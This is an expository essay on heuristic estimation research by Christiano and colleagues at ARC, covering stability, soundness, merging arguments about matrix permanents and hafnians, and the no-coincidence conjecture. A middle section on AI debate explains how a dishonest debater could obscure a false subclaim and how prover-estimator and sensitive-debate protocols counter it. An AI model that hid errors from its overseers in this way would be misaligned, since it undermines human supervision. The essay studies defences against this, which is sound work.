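However, the condition covers every argument that exists, including those nobody could find. If some input does give all zeros, writing it down and working through the calculation proves this, and an estimator that respects proofs must raise its estimate to 1. If no input does, checking every input proves that, and the estimate must fall to 0. So no estimator that respects proofs can give an estimate of 63% and satisfy the condition as literally stated. Limiting the length of arguments would not help in the first case, because the proof needs only one 256-bit input and a short calculation. The condition is reasonable here only if we restrict it to arguments that someone could feasibly find.

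This difficulty does not arise for twin primes because the exact count should be close to μ. A complete count would barely change the estimate, although a selective one could still change it substantially.

### The order of moves

Christiano and colleagues also define a weaker property, heuristic plausibility, which can be described as a game about a statement φ. A skeptic presents any finite set of arguments to lower the estimated probability of φ, and a supporter then adds any finite set to raise it. The result of best play is written inf sup Ẽ(φ), where "inf" refers to the skeptic's minimizing and "sup" to the supporter's maximizing. φ is heuristically plausible if this value is above 0, meaning the skeptic cannot push the estimate towards zero and keep it there.

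If the supporter moves first and the skeptic replies, the value is sup inf Ẽ(φ). This is never higher than inf sup Ẽ(φ), the value when the skeptic moves first, because moving last is an advantage.

An estimate is stable exactly when the order in which the players present their arguments doesn't matter. Suppose the supporter has a set of arguments A that keeps the estimate above μ − δ whatever anyone adds, and the skeptic has a set B that keeps it below μ + δ. Any set that contains both A and B then gives an estimate within δ of μ, so A and B together can serve as π. Conversely, if a suitable π exists, either player can present it first and hold the estimate near μ.

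### Soundness

Christiano and colleagues call an estimator sound if every true statement is heuristically plausible. A true statement only needs a probability above zero, but this requirement is much stronger for statements about all whole numbers. If each number n has an independent chance of 1/n of being an exception, the probability of no exceptions is zero. If the chance is 1/n² for every n from 2 onwards, the probability is 1/2. So for every true statement of this kind that a computer can check case by case, a sound estimator needs an argument that exceptions become rare quickly enough.

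In other words, no such statement is true purely by coincidence. If twin primes stopped appearing after some point, there would have to be an argument explaining why. Christiano and colleagues treat this as a prediction about mathematics, and think mathematicians have found adequate heuristic explanations for most well-studied patterns.

One of their examples dates from 1853, when Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that slightly more primes leave a remainder of 3 than of 1 when divided by 4. Many decades later, mathematicians found a heuristic explanation, which suggests that primes and their powers, taken together, should be split evenly between the two remainders. The square of an odd prime always leaves a remainder of 1, so to balance the squares, more of the primes themselves must leave a remainder of 3.

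Christiano and colleagues' best candidate for a counterexample is the consistency of strong axiom systems, such as the standard axioms of set theory. There are infinitely many possible proofs, and if each has some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one almost certainly will. The structure of the axioms may provide a counterargument, but they think it is too early to tell whether a good estimator would accept it.

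They also propose a quantitative version, in which inf sup Ẽ(φ) should be more than a small constant times 2⁻ᵏ if φ is k bits long. We can't expect an estimator to do much better in general, because exactly one of the 2ᵏ possible statements about the first k bits of a random number is true, and no estimator could determine which.

For statements about finite objects, soundness is trivial, since checking every case is a proof. Yet an estimator would be unreasonable if the only way to persuade it that a circuit always returns 1 was to try all its inputs. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest counting the length of the arguments. If a skeptic has presented π⁻ against a true statement φ, the supporter should have a reply π⁺ for which

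|π⁺| − log Ẽ(φ, π⁻, π⁺) < |φ| + |π⁻| + δ

Here the bars denote length and δ is a constant. The supporter's reply can be about as long as the statement and the skeptic's arguments combined, and a shorter reply allows a lower final probability. An exhaustive check of a circuit with 256 input bits is far too long to qualify. They let the reply's length grow with |π⁻| because of cherry-picking, but they doubt that this fully solves the problem.

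### Estimators that pass for the wrong reasons

An estimator can satisfy the stability condition on any finite list of examples by storing the expected answers and ignoring all arguments. Christiano and colleagues would therefore test a proposed estimator on similar examples that its designers had not seen. They planned to publish a longer list and keep a large private test set. They also suggest looking for an estimator too simple to store the answers, or judging informally whether it would generalize.

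Soundness is just as easy to achieve in uninteresting ways. An estimator could defer to whoever argues last or, if the order of arguments can't affect its estimate, to the longest argument, since the second player can always write a longer one. Every statement is then plausible, whether true or false.

Other estimators are sound because they never assign zero probability without a disproof, or because they always allow that a statement might be true for some undiscovered reason. An estimator that generalizes from examples is also likely to be sound. If it gives a claim a 50% chance once the claim has held for the first 10¹⁰⁰ numbers, a supporter of a true claim can always supply enough examples. Because estimators can be sound in these ways, Christiano and colleagues are interested in soundness only for estimators that reason from the structure of a problem and have the other properties they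 want.

### A sentence with no stable estimate

Even a good estimator may oscillate forever on some sentences. Let G be the sentence "sup inf Ẽ(G) = 0," which refers to its own estimate. It means that whatever arguments a supporter of G presents, a skeptic can reply with arguments that bring the estimate for G as close to zero as they like.

If the estimate settled near 1, the supporter would have arguments that no skeptic could overcome, so G would be false; if it settled at 0, G would be true. The estimator would be confidently wrong in both cases. Christiano and colleagues expect a good estimator not to settle at either value. Each time the supporter raises the estimate, the skeptic can point out that the high estimate is evidence against G. Once the skeptic has lowered it, the supporter can point out that the skeptic's success is evidence for G. On this account, G is true and heuristically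 plausible but has no stable estimate.

The table below gives the values of the two games for this sentence and some earlier examples. For the cut-off sum from the discussion of cherry-picking, the players argue about the sum's value instead of a probability.

| Case | Supporter moves last (inf sup) | Skeptic moves last (sup inf) |
|---|---|---|
| A stable estimate of μ | about μ | about μ |
| An estimator that always returns 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
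| An estimator that defers to the longest argument | 1 | 0 |
| The oscillating sum, cut off at −1 and 1 | 1 | −1 |
| The sentence G | 1 | 0 |

### Dung and Pollock on acceptable arguments

Researchers on argumentation have studied the similar question of which arguments survive objections. In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a theory that ignores the content of arguments and considers only which ones attack which others. An argument is acceptable relative to a set of arguments if each of its attackers is attacked by a member of the set.

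Suppose B attacks A, and C attacks B. If nothing attacks C, we accept C and reject B. Since B was A's only attacker, we accept A again, which is called reinstatement.

In the Nixon diamond, the argument that Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker and the argument that he is not because he is a Republican attack each other. The more permissive standards in Dung's theory allow two extensions, each containing one of the arguments, while the most cautious standard leaves both undecided. If a survey found that most Quaker Republicans are pacifists, an argument based on it would attack the Republican argument and reinstate the Quaker one.

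Heuristic arguments rarely attack each other so completely. For twin primes, the correction for 2 doubles the original estimate, and the corrections for 3 and larger primes undo most of that increase but don't reinstate the original estimate.

Acceptance in Dung's theory also depends on the arguments we start with. Even an argument that nothing attacks can stop being accepted when someone adds a new one. The stability condition requires an estimate to survive every such addition.

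The philosopher John Pollock came closer to this with his idea of warrant. A conclusion may be justified at one stage of reasoning and defeated at the next. It is warranted if it is undefeated at some stage and remains so however long the reasoning continues. As with the stability condition, there has to be a point after which nothing changes the conclusion.

Pollock had in mind a reasoner who works through all the relevant arguments, whereas the stability condition lets an adversary choose which ones to include. For the infinite sum with random signs, the reasoner would settle on an estimate, but the adversary could keep changing it.

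Stability resembles skeptical reasoning, which accepts only what holds in every extension, because both require agreement across many sets. Skeptical reasoning requires it across complete extensions that rest on conflicting defaults, while stability requires it across smaller and larger collections of arguments, all of which the same estimator has merged by the same method.

An estimate can therefore be stable where a skeptical reasoner would reach no conclusion. For Nixon, three presumptions of independence could give three different probabilities. Three estimators could each adopt a different presumption and keep the resulting estimate whatever further arguments they were given, unless they received new data about Quaker Republicans. All three estimates would be stable, and at least two would be wrong. Requiring stability rules out estimators whose answers change too easily, but it isn't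 enough to determine which of several stable estimators to trust.

### Who decides what is spurious

The condition is supposed to exclude spurious arguments, but Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they have not defined "spurious." Instead, they choose examples where a large revision would astonish experts. Any significant change to the twin prime estimate would be a major event in number theory, so an argument that produces such a change is probably spurious.

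Experts can wrongly expect an estimate to survive further arguments. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³, someone who knew only the first heuristic argument would have expected the probability of a solution to stay at 1 and set μ to 1. An estimator that correctly accepted the later analysis would then have failed their test. Held-out examples prevent an estimator from memorizing the answers, but they don't help if the people who wrote the answers share a mistake.

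Choosing problems that mathematicians have studied for a long time makes such mistakes less likely, and a few wrong answers would matter little in a large test set. But the test then measures performance only on questions where people already have well-founded expectations, and nobody has comparable expectations about the inside of a large neural network.

Nobody can check the condition directly, because searching for a misleading set of arguments and not finding one doesn't prove that none exists. Finding one would rule out a proposed π. Christiano and colleagues do not expect a proof of soundness for any interesting estimator, so they offer the stability condition as a target to meet on as many examples as possible. In practice, testing would mean asking people or programs to try to overturn the estimates. If they failed, we would learn that misleading arguments are hard to find, which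 is the version of the condition that makes sense for SHA-256.

The condition applies only to examples where someone has a good reason to expect a stable estimate, so quantities without one are less of a problem for it than they first appear. Christiano and colleagues accept that other estimates may oscillate, and say that allowing this seems to avoid most paradoxes of self-reference. However, a user who sees a new estimate may not know whether to expect it to be stable.

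### Prover-estimator debate

A different notion of stability comes from research on AI debate. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, argue in front of a human judge. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, Bob challenges one, and they repeat this until the disputed subclaim is simple enough for the judge to settle.

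This can fail even when Bob knows that Alice is wrong. Suppose x is the product of two large primes and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. A fast test shows both of them that x is not prime, so at least one subclaim must be false, but finding it would mean factoring x, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

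Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what Bob has to do. He no longer needs to find the mistake, only to say how likely each subclaim is:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob assigns probabilities to the possible answers.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
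4. That subclaim becomes the current claim. If Bob's new probabilities are inconsistent with his previous one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains a reward. If they are inconsistent in the other direction, she loses one.
5. In the last round, the human judge's answer takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will usually pick a true one, and his estimate for it will be off by 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he will be off by about one percentage point. Her reward is proportional to his error, so she gains very little from obfuscation.

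### Stability under small errors

Bob can now defeat a correct argument by being slightly wrong about many subclaims at once. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that tolerate small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. This must hold for every ε, however the errors are correlated.

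Suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and 66 of 99 do. Overturning the majority takes errors in 17 of the 66, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If each supporting study has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the majority is overturned about once in 5,000 times. With the worst possible correlation, in which errors always come 17 at a time, it is overturned 39% of the time. The definition uses the 39% figure, so it does not rely on a presumption of independence.

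By contrast, an argument that needs all of its q subclaims to be true has ρ = q. If each of 100 subclaims has a 1% chance of being wrong, and exactly one of them is always wrong, the conclusion is certain to be wrong.

Stability prevents Bob from hiding a large error among small ones. If ρ is 4 and his probability for a claim is off by 40 points, he must either be inconsistent, which Alice can exploit immediately, or be off by at least 10 points on some subclaim. The error can shrink by a factor of four each round, but the rewards grow by the same factor, so Bob gains nothing by delaying its discovery.

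The first part of the main theorem assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and that her argument is ρ-stable, with each condition failing on at most a fraction γ of the questions. Whatever Bob does, she then has an honest strategy that earns an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions. Here d is the number of levels in the debate, so with ρ = 4 and d = 3 the guaranteed reward is 1/256. The second part does not assume stability. For every strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. Therefore, if training reaches an equilibrium in which Bob responds well to whatever Alice does, and the assumptions rarely fail, her answers will nearly always be right.

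An unstable argument can make Alice lose when she is right, but it doesn't help her win when she is wrong. This safeguard depends on being able to reject an argument without giving an answer, which a heuristic estimator cannot do.

Bob's strategy needs more computation than Alice's by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This term is about 33,000 for five subclaims, but it would be about 10⁸⁹ for the 99 studies. The protocol is practical only if Alice splits claims into a few parts at a time.

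An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### A simpler protocol and a lower bound

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen have since proposed a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice states which of her subclaims are true. Bob can then either win immediately by showing that her argument is too sensitive to errors, or pick one subclaim to examine further. If Alice says that two-thirds of the studies support the drug when most do not, at least a quarter of the studies she counts as supporting it do not. If Bob picks one of those she counts at random, he has at least a 1/4 chance of finding a false subclaim.

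With three levels, his chance of exposing her is at least 1/64, so in about 300 debates he would catch her 99% of the time. With 99 subclaims at each level, checking every branch would mean examining 970,299 points.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, whereas in the new protocol a single strategy works against every Alice. The order of choices differs in the same way between inf sup and sup inf. The new guarantee also holds for each individual question, while the earlier one was an average over many questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had believed that an average guarantee was the best possible.

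Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it can ask the judge questions but assumes nothing about how the judge answers them. The number of questions must grow at least in proportion to ρᵈ, so the extra questions that sensitive arguments require are not specific to one design.

### Which arguments are stable

It is less clear how many important arguments are stable. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the original version, reports that stable arguments exist when there are enough independent pieces of evidence, because a majority vote can be right even when some pieces are wrong. A majority of three independent pieces, each 90% reliable, is right 97% of the time, but this falls to 90% if all three are always wrong together.

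This brings back the presumption of independence. The original paper acknowledged that consulting the judge cannot verify independence. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post by a self-described outsider to the field, takes up this point.

Beth Barnes, who described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, praised the technical work but objected that the stability requirement excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she said the result should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem in practice. Irving agreed, and both wanted more experiments. This seems right because the theorems show what debate can do with stable arguments but not how often people or AI systems can find such arguments.

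Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could use machine-checked proofs for claims that need exact reasoning, and debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. The heuristic argument for twin primes fits neither category well. A machine could check each correction for a small prime, but the estimate also depends on the absence of other important correlations, and nobody knows how to split that claim into parts a judge could check.

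## Matrix permanents: combining arguments so that errors are unpredictable

Three estimators can each give a stable probability that Nixon is a pacifist even though at least two of them are wrong, so stability alone does not determine how to combine arguments. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues proposed another requirement, the principle of unpredictable errors, under which an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimate was probably too low, it should already have raised the estimate.

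For example, the estimate of the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 to √120 falls from 90 to 78 as the estimator learns the digits, but nobody who had seen only the first few could have predicted the fall. Changes in a Bayesian reasoner's estimates are unpredictable in the same way. The current estimate always equals the average of the estimates the reasoner expects to have later, because any change the reasoner could foresee would already be part of the current estimate.

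### Iterated estimation and error orthogonality

The simplest formal version is iterated estimation. Let Π be a set of arguments about a quantity Y, and let Π′ be a smaller set contained in Π. The requirement is

Ẽ(Ẽ(Y, Π), Π′) = Ẽ(Y, Π′)

The inner Ẽ(Y, Π) is the estimate of Y given all the arguments in Π. The outer Ẽ estimates that number using only Π′, and the result should equal the estimator's current estimate of Y. For instance, given only the first digit, the estimator should predict that its estimate after the second digit will be 90.5, although the actual estimate will be 90.

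Error orthogonality is more demanding. It concerns a second quantity X, and two sets of arguments Π₁ and Π₂ that are both contained in Π:

Ẽ((Y − Ẽ(Y, Π)) · Ẽ(X, Π₁), Π₂) = 0

By the estimator's own estimate, its error on Y should be uncorrelated with any estimate it could make from arguments it has already used. Let X be the first of the twenty digits. Once an estimator has used this digit, its error depends only on the other nineteen, so the first digit doesn't help predict the error. But if an estimator receives the calculation of the first digit, doesn't use it, and still estimates the sum at 90, its estimate will be 4.5 too low on average when the digit is 9 and 4.5 too high when it is 0.

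When arguments disagree, we can test a combined estimate by checking whether its error is correlated with any one argument's estimate. If it is, we could improve the combined estimate by adding some multiple of that argument's estimate.

However, an estimator could satisfy iterated estimation trivially, by checking whether the expression it is given has the form Ẽ(Y, Π) and, if so, returning Ẽ(Y, Π′). Christiano and colleagues want the property to follow from how the estimator reasons in general, and they leave open whether this trick would still work for an estimator that also had to be linear and respect proofs. The equations are also hard to use in designing an estimator. Even the simplest case involves an estimate of the estimator's own output, so it gives little guidance on how to estimate an ordinary sum or product.

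### Accuracy over a distribution

To avoid these problems, Christiano and colleagues replace the outer estimate with an average over many similar problems. They choose a probability distribution over problems and call an estimator f accurate with respect to a predictor X if the average of (Y − f)X is zero. If X is the constant 1, the errors average zero. If X is f, the errors are uncorrelated with the estimates, and the estimator is called self-accurate.

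Suppose Y is 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator 3c₂ ignores the first term, so its error is 2c₁. This error averages zero and is independent of 3c₂, so the estimator has the right average and is self-accurate. But it is not accurate with respect to c₁, because the error times c₁ averages 2 rather than 0. Adding 2c₁ to the estimate would make it exact.

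An estimator is accurate with respect to X exactly when adding a multiple of X cannot reduce its average squared error. Linear regression uses the weights that minimize this error, so its result is the only weighted sum of the input estimates that is accurate with respect to all of them. Regression is therefore a general way to merge arguments. It requires only the average products of the estimates with each other and with the true values, whereas merging S_in and S_out for Hamiltonian cycles required an ingenious choice of random experiment.

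### Three estimates of a permanent

Christiano and colleagues test this approach on the permanents of n × n matrices. A permanent is the sum of n! products, each with one entry from every row and column. Calculating it exactly is #P-hard even when every entry is 0 or 1. *An analysis of a random algorithm for estimating all the matchings* (2007) cites a polynomial-time algorithm for approximating the permanent of a matrix without negative entries, so the claim in ARC's summary of the work that nobody can approximate a permanent efficiently is too strong for these matrices.

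Three presumptions of independence give three quick estimates:

- The row estimate, E_row, is n! times the product of the row averages. It presumes that the choice of column in one row has no bearing on the choice in another.
- The column estimate, E_col, does the same with the column averages.
- The matrix estimate, E_ms, is n! times the nth power of the average entry.

E_row, E_col and E_ms correspond to S_out, S_in and S₀ for Hamiltonian cycles. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The row averages are 1.5 and 3.5, so E_row is 2 × 1.5 × 3.5 = 10.5. E_col is 12 and E_ms is 12.5.

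To merge these estimates by regression, we need a distribution of matrices, and the paper uses matrices with independent standard normal entries. E_row is already self-accurate over this distribution. If we shuffle the entries within each row in every possible way, the average permanent is exactly E_row, so E_row is the best estimate for anyone who knows the entries in each row but not their order. E_col is self-accurate by the same argument applied to columns.

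For 2 × 2 matrices, the regression of the permanent on E_row and E_col is two-thirds of their sum. Its error is still correlated with E_ms, even though the errors of E_row and E_col are not. Including E_ms and a constant changes the weights and gives

E_row + E_col − E_ms + 1/2

The combination reduces squared error on average. Always guessing 0 has an average squared error of 2, E_row alone has 1, the regression on E_row and E_col has 2/3, and the regression on all three has 1/2.

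The table compares this regression with the ratio E_row × E_col / E_ms, which has the same form as the merger for Hamiltonian cycles.

| Rows of the matrix | Permanent | E_row | E_col | E_ms | Regression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (3, 4) | 10 | 10.5 | 12 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 10.08 |
| (3, −2), (1, 0) | −2 | 0.5 | −4 | 0.5 | −3.5 | −4 |
| (2, 1), (−1, −2) | −5 | −4.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −4.5 | undefined |
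| (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| (4, 0), (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1.5 | 0 |

For the second matrix, E_row and E_col have opposite signs, and both mergers get the sign right. For the third, E_ms is zero, so the ratio is undefined, but the regression comes close. The regression does worse on the last two matrices, which have no negative entries.

### Estimates that should not be negative

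The estimate of −1.5 for the last matrix is impossible, since a matrix without negative entries cannot have a negative permanent. ARC does not object to an unreasonable first estimate, but expects someone who notices the problem to be able to correct it. Christiano and colleagues found no natural way to do this while keeping the estimator accurate.

The obvious correction is to raise negative estimates to 0 whenever the matrix has no negative entries. This always brings the estimate closer to the true value. But because it raises some estimates and lowers none, the errors no longer average zero, so the estimator is no longer accurate in the technical sense. We could instead return the same constant for every matrix without negative entries and adjust the weights for all the others. With the right numbers this might satisfy every condition, but it ignores all three arguments in the cases we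 were trying to fix.

The ratio is never negative for these matrices, and the reasoning behind the Hamiltonian merger supports it too, but it is not accurate either. Over the sixteen 2 × 2 matrices of zeros and ones, the permanent averages 0.5, while the ratio averages only 0.41 (counting it as 0 for the zero matrix). Replacing E_ms with a version that never picks the same entry twice, similar to the correction for repeated edges in the Hamiltonian example, raises the ratio's average to 0.47.

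ARC attributes the conflict to the fact that the ratio is multiplicative, while accuracy concerns what we can gain by adding estimates together. The distribution of matrices also contributes. Only one in 16 random 2 × 2 matrices has no negative entries, and only one in 2¹⁰⁰ random 10 × 10 matrices does, so an estimator can be accurate over the whole distribution and still be badly wrong on all of these. Fitting the regression to matrices of zeros and ones helps but doesn't remove the problem, since the best combination of E_row, E_col and a constant then estimates the permanent of the zero matrix as −0.03 instead of 0.

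### The overlap between two arguments

Regression also needs to know how strongly the estimates are correlated, which can be very hard to find out. Christiano and colleagues show this for the average product of n jointly normal variables with mean 0. By a theorem of Leon Isserlis from 1918, this average is a sum over all the ways of dividing the variables into pairs. For each way, we multiply the covariances of the pairs. With four variables there are three ways, so the average of Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄ is

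Cov(Z₁,Z₂)Cov(Z₃,Z₄) + Cov(Z₁,Z₃)Cov(Z₂,Z₄) + Cov(Z₁,Z₄)Cov(Z₂,Z₃)

With twenty variables, the sum has 654,729,075 terms, one for each way of pairing the variables. This sum is the hafnian of the covariance matrix. *Hafnians, perfect matchings and Gaussian matrices* (2014) describes it as apparently harder to estimate than the permanent, because many methods for approximating permanents fail for hafnians. For matrices without negative entries, *On randomized estimators of the Hafnian of a nonnegative matrix* (2023) analyzes a method that averages the determinants of randomly generated matrices.

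An argument about the hafnian can calculate some of the products and count the rest as 0. Suppose that, with four variables, one argument adds up the first two products and another adds up the last two. Adding the two estimates would count the middle product twice. If the covariances are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the products are uncorrelated, and regression gives each argument a weight of 2/3. The middle product then counts 4/3 times and the others 2/3 times. If the arguments shared no products, each would have a weight of 1.

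The weights therefore depend on how many products the arguments have in common. This is easy to count when the arguments list only a few products, but a short argument can cover too many to list. For example, with 100 variables, we could divide them into 25 groups of four, add the three products within each group, and multiply the 25 results. This covers 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, of the products in the full sum.

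Christiano and colleagues prove that finding the overlap between two such arguments is #P-hard. They start with a logical formula made of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₅," and translate it into two arguments:

1. For each place where a variable appears in the formula, they create four objects and two ways of pairing them, one standing for "true" and the other for "false."
2. The first argument covers the pairings that give each variable the same value everywhere it appears.
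3. The second covers the pairings that make every clause true. Each clause has three variables and so eight possible settings, seven of which make it true. This argument doesn't check whether a variable has the same value in different clauses.

A pairing belongs to both arguments only if it gives each variable a single value and makes every clause true, so the size of the overlap is the number of solutions to the formula. Both arguments are easy to write down and evaluate, but anyone who could always find the right regression weights could count the solutions to any such formula.

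The proof covers only weighted sums. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no other efficient way of merging two arguments would be accurate with respect to both of them and to itself. They also doubt that attaching advice to each argument would help, since an estimator would seem to need advice about every pair of arguments it might have to combine.

### Approximate merging

An estimator can often approximate the weights by sampling random pairings from one argument, checking what share also belong to the other, and using the estimated overlaps in the regression. Christiano and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the resulting errors are nearly uncorrelated with each argument's estimate and with the merged estimate.

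The method becomes slow when arguments overlap heavily. The bound on the number of samples grows as 1/σ⁴, where σ measures how far the estimates are from being redundant. For two arguments that cover equally many products and share 99% of them, σ is 0.01, so the bound is 100 million times higher than for arguments with no overlap. If they cover exponentially many products and differ in only one, the bound is exponentially high. An estimator with only two such arguments could drop one and lose little, but with many arguments, some combination can be nearly redundant even if no two are alike.

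Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, would probably avoid this slowdown, but Christiano and colleagues believe its estimates might not be self-accurate. It is an open question whether a fast approximate method exists for all cases.

Engineers have a similar problem when they combine estimates whose errors may be correlated to an unknown degree. *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* (2025) studies rules that give a cautious margin of error even when the correlation is unknown. For example, if two sensors each have an error variance of 1, their average has a variance of 0.5 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical, so a cautious engineer would report 1. A heuristic estimator could likewise average two arguments. But if the arguments covered different products, the estimator would count each product at half its value, and its error would be entirely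 predictable.

### The choice of distribution

Christiano and colleagues consider the arbitrary choice of distribution perhaps the greatest limitation of accuracy. For the 2 × 2 matrix of ones, E_row and E_col both give the correct permanent, 2. The regression on these two estimates returns 2.67 when we fit it to matrices with normally distributed entries, and 2.08 when we fit it with a constant term to random matrices of zeros and ones.

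The effect is larger for bigger matrices. For 10 × 10 matrices with normally distributed entries, E_row and E_col are almost uncorrelated and each captures a different small part of the permanent, so the regression on all three estimates adds these two almost in full. For the 10 × 10 matrix of ones, all three estimates equal the true value of 3,628,800, but the regression returns about 7.2 million. The regression has the smallest squared error of any weighted sum of the three estimates and a constant, when averaged over a class of matrices in which a matrix of ones is extremely unusual.

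This is the reference class problem again. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with suitable statistics, but the narrowest class that contains a given matrix contains only that matrix, and finding the average permanent for that class means calculating the permanent. We have to choose a distribution somewhere between this class and the class of all matrices, and the matrix does not determine which one.

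The individual estimates depend much less on the choice of distribution. E_row is self-accurate over any distribution that stays the same when the entries within each row are shuffled, including both distributions above. The choice matters mainly when we merge E_row with E_col, the step where we needed a rule for resolving conflicts.

For these reasons, Christiano and colleagues rejected accuracy as a formal version of their principle. They still believe a good estimator's errors should be unpredictable, and would like a definition that doesn't depend on a distribution, but they did not have one.

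Some problems specify the distribution of their inputs. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in May 2026, returns to random permanents and measures an estimator by its average squared error over random matrices. If every entry is 1 or −1 at random, the n! products are uncorrelated with each other. An estimator can then trivially match random sampling by calculating some of the products, counting the rest as 0, and adding up the results without weights. Random matrices of zeros and ones are harder, and ARC's method for them still does worse than sampling. An ARC researcher writes that many of the organization's newer algorithms build their estimates from terms that are "subjectively uncorrelated," meaning that a well-informed observer with limited computing power would see no connection between them. Such terms are easy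 to merge, but only if the presumption that they are uncorrelated is right.

### Selected arguments

Errors that are unpredictable on average can still be predictable to someone who knows how the arguments were chosen. If the twenty digits are random and an advocate shows only those above 4.5, the estimate will average 115, but the true sum averages 90. If the advocate had chosen which digits to show before calculating any of them, the errors would average zero.

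Accuracy doesn't prevent this, because it treats an argument as a program that we could run on every problem in the distribution. A program that calculated all twenty digits and printed only the high ones would do little harm, because Christiano and colleagues count the program's code and every step it performs as part of the argument, so the estimator would also receive the low digits. But the advocate can run that program in private, note where the high digits are, and submit a shorter program that calculates only those. The shorter program is perfectly accurate over random digits, since the same positions would usually hold a mixture of high and low digits, and it misleads only on the problem for which the advocate chose it.

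Christiano and colleagues suggest that surprise accounting, an idea from their co-author Jacob Hilton, might help with part of this. This method penalizes an argument for each computation it contains, which favors short arguments that explain a result over long ones that calculate it piece by piece. They claim only that it would help people search for better arguments to give an estimator, not that it would stop cherry-picked arguments from making the estimator inaccurate.

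## Circuits and neural networks: arguments as advice to an algorithm

The estimators that Christiano and colleagues described in 2022 and 2024 must merge a set of arguments that may disagree. Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has mostly worked on a different kind of problem, in which an algorithm examines a circuit or a neural network with the help of a single string that describes its structure. ARC calls this string advice and still writes it as π. Since there is only one string, at first sight there is nothing to merge.

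### The no-coincidence conjecture

Timothy Gowers has proposed that whenever something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of pi were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs.

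The circuits take in 3n bits and return 3n bits. A circuit C has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the outputs behave like independent random strings, each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of ending in n zeros, and the chance that none of them does is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10 there are about a million such inputs, each with about a one in a thousand chance of hitting, and the chance that they all miss is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits do have the property, such as one that flips every bit and so turns n final zeros into n final ones.

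According to the conjecture, there is an algorithm V that runs in polynomial time, takes a circuit and an advice string, and meets two conditions:

1. For every circuit that has the property, some advice string of polynomial length makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

The first condition resembles the earlier requirement that every true statement be heuristically plausible, but it also limits the length of the argument. The second stops V from accepting everything. ARC first tried a simpler property, that a circuit always outputs 1, but then V could run the circuit on a few random inputs and ignore the advice. Sampling doesn't help with P, because a random input that ends in n zeros has only a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating it.

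If V had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. The 99% requirement lets V wrongly accept some circuits, and V has to do so. An example is a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible structure. Only 2ⁿ settings of those 2n bits end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing n final zeros, so about 37% of such circuits have the property. V must accept these, but the only structure that advice can use is the unchanged bits, which the other 63% also have, so V will accept those too.

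A heuristic estimator would also have to account for evidence against the property. For a circuit in the 63%, a skeptic could write down an input that violates the property, and an estimator that respects proofs would have to lower its probability from 37% to 0. V doesn't have to account for such evidence, because a circuit passes if any string works, even if others fail.

This is close to credulous reasoning, which accepts a statement if it holds in at least one extension, and so may also accept its negation because of another. V avoids this contradiction only because it doesn't test for the negation. A second algorithm, built to test whether a circuit plausibly lacks the property, would accept many of the same circuits.

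It is also unclear in general which coincidences are outrageous enough to need a reason. Hilton hopes to settle this using the complexity of the statement rather than mathematicians' taste. For example, ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities. If each should occur 1% of the time, about ten will occur by chance, so finding one is not surprising.

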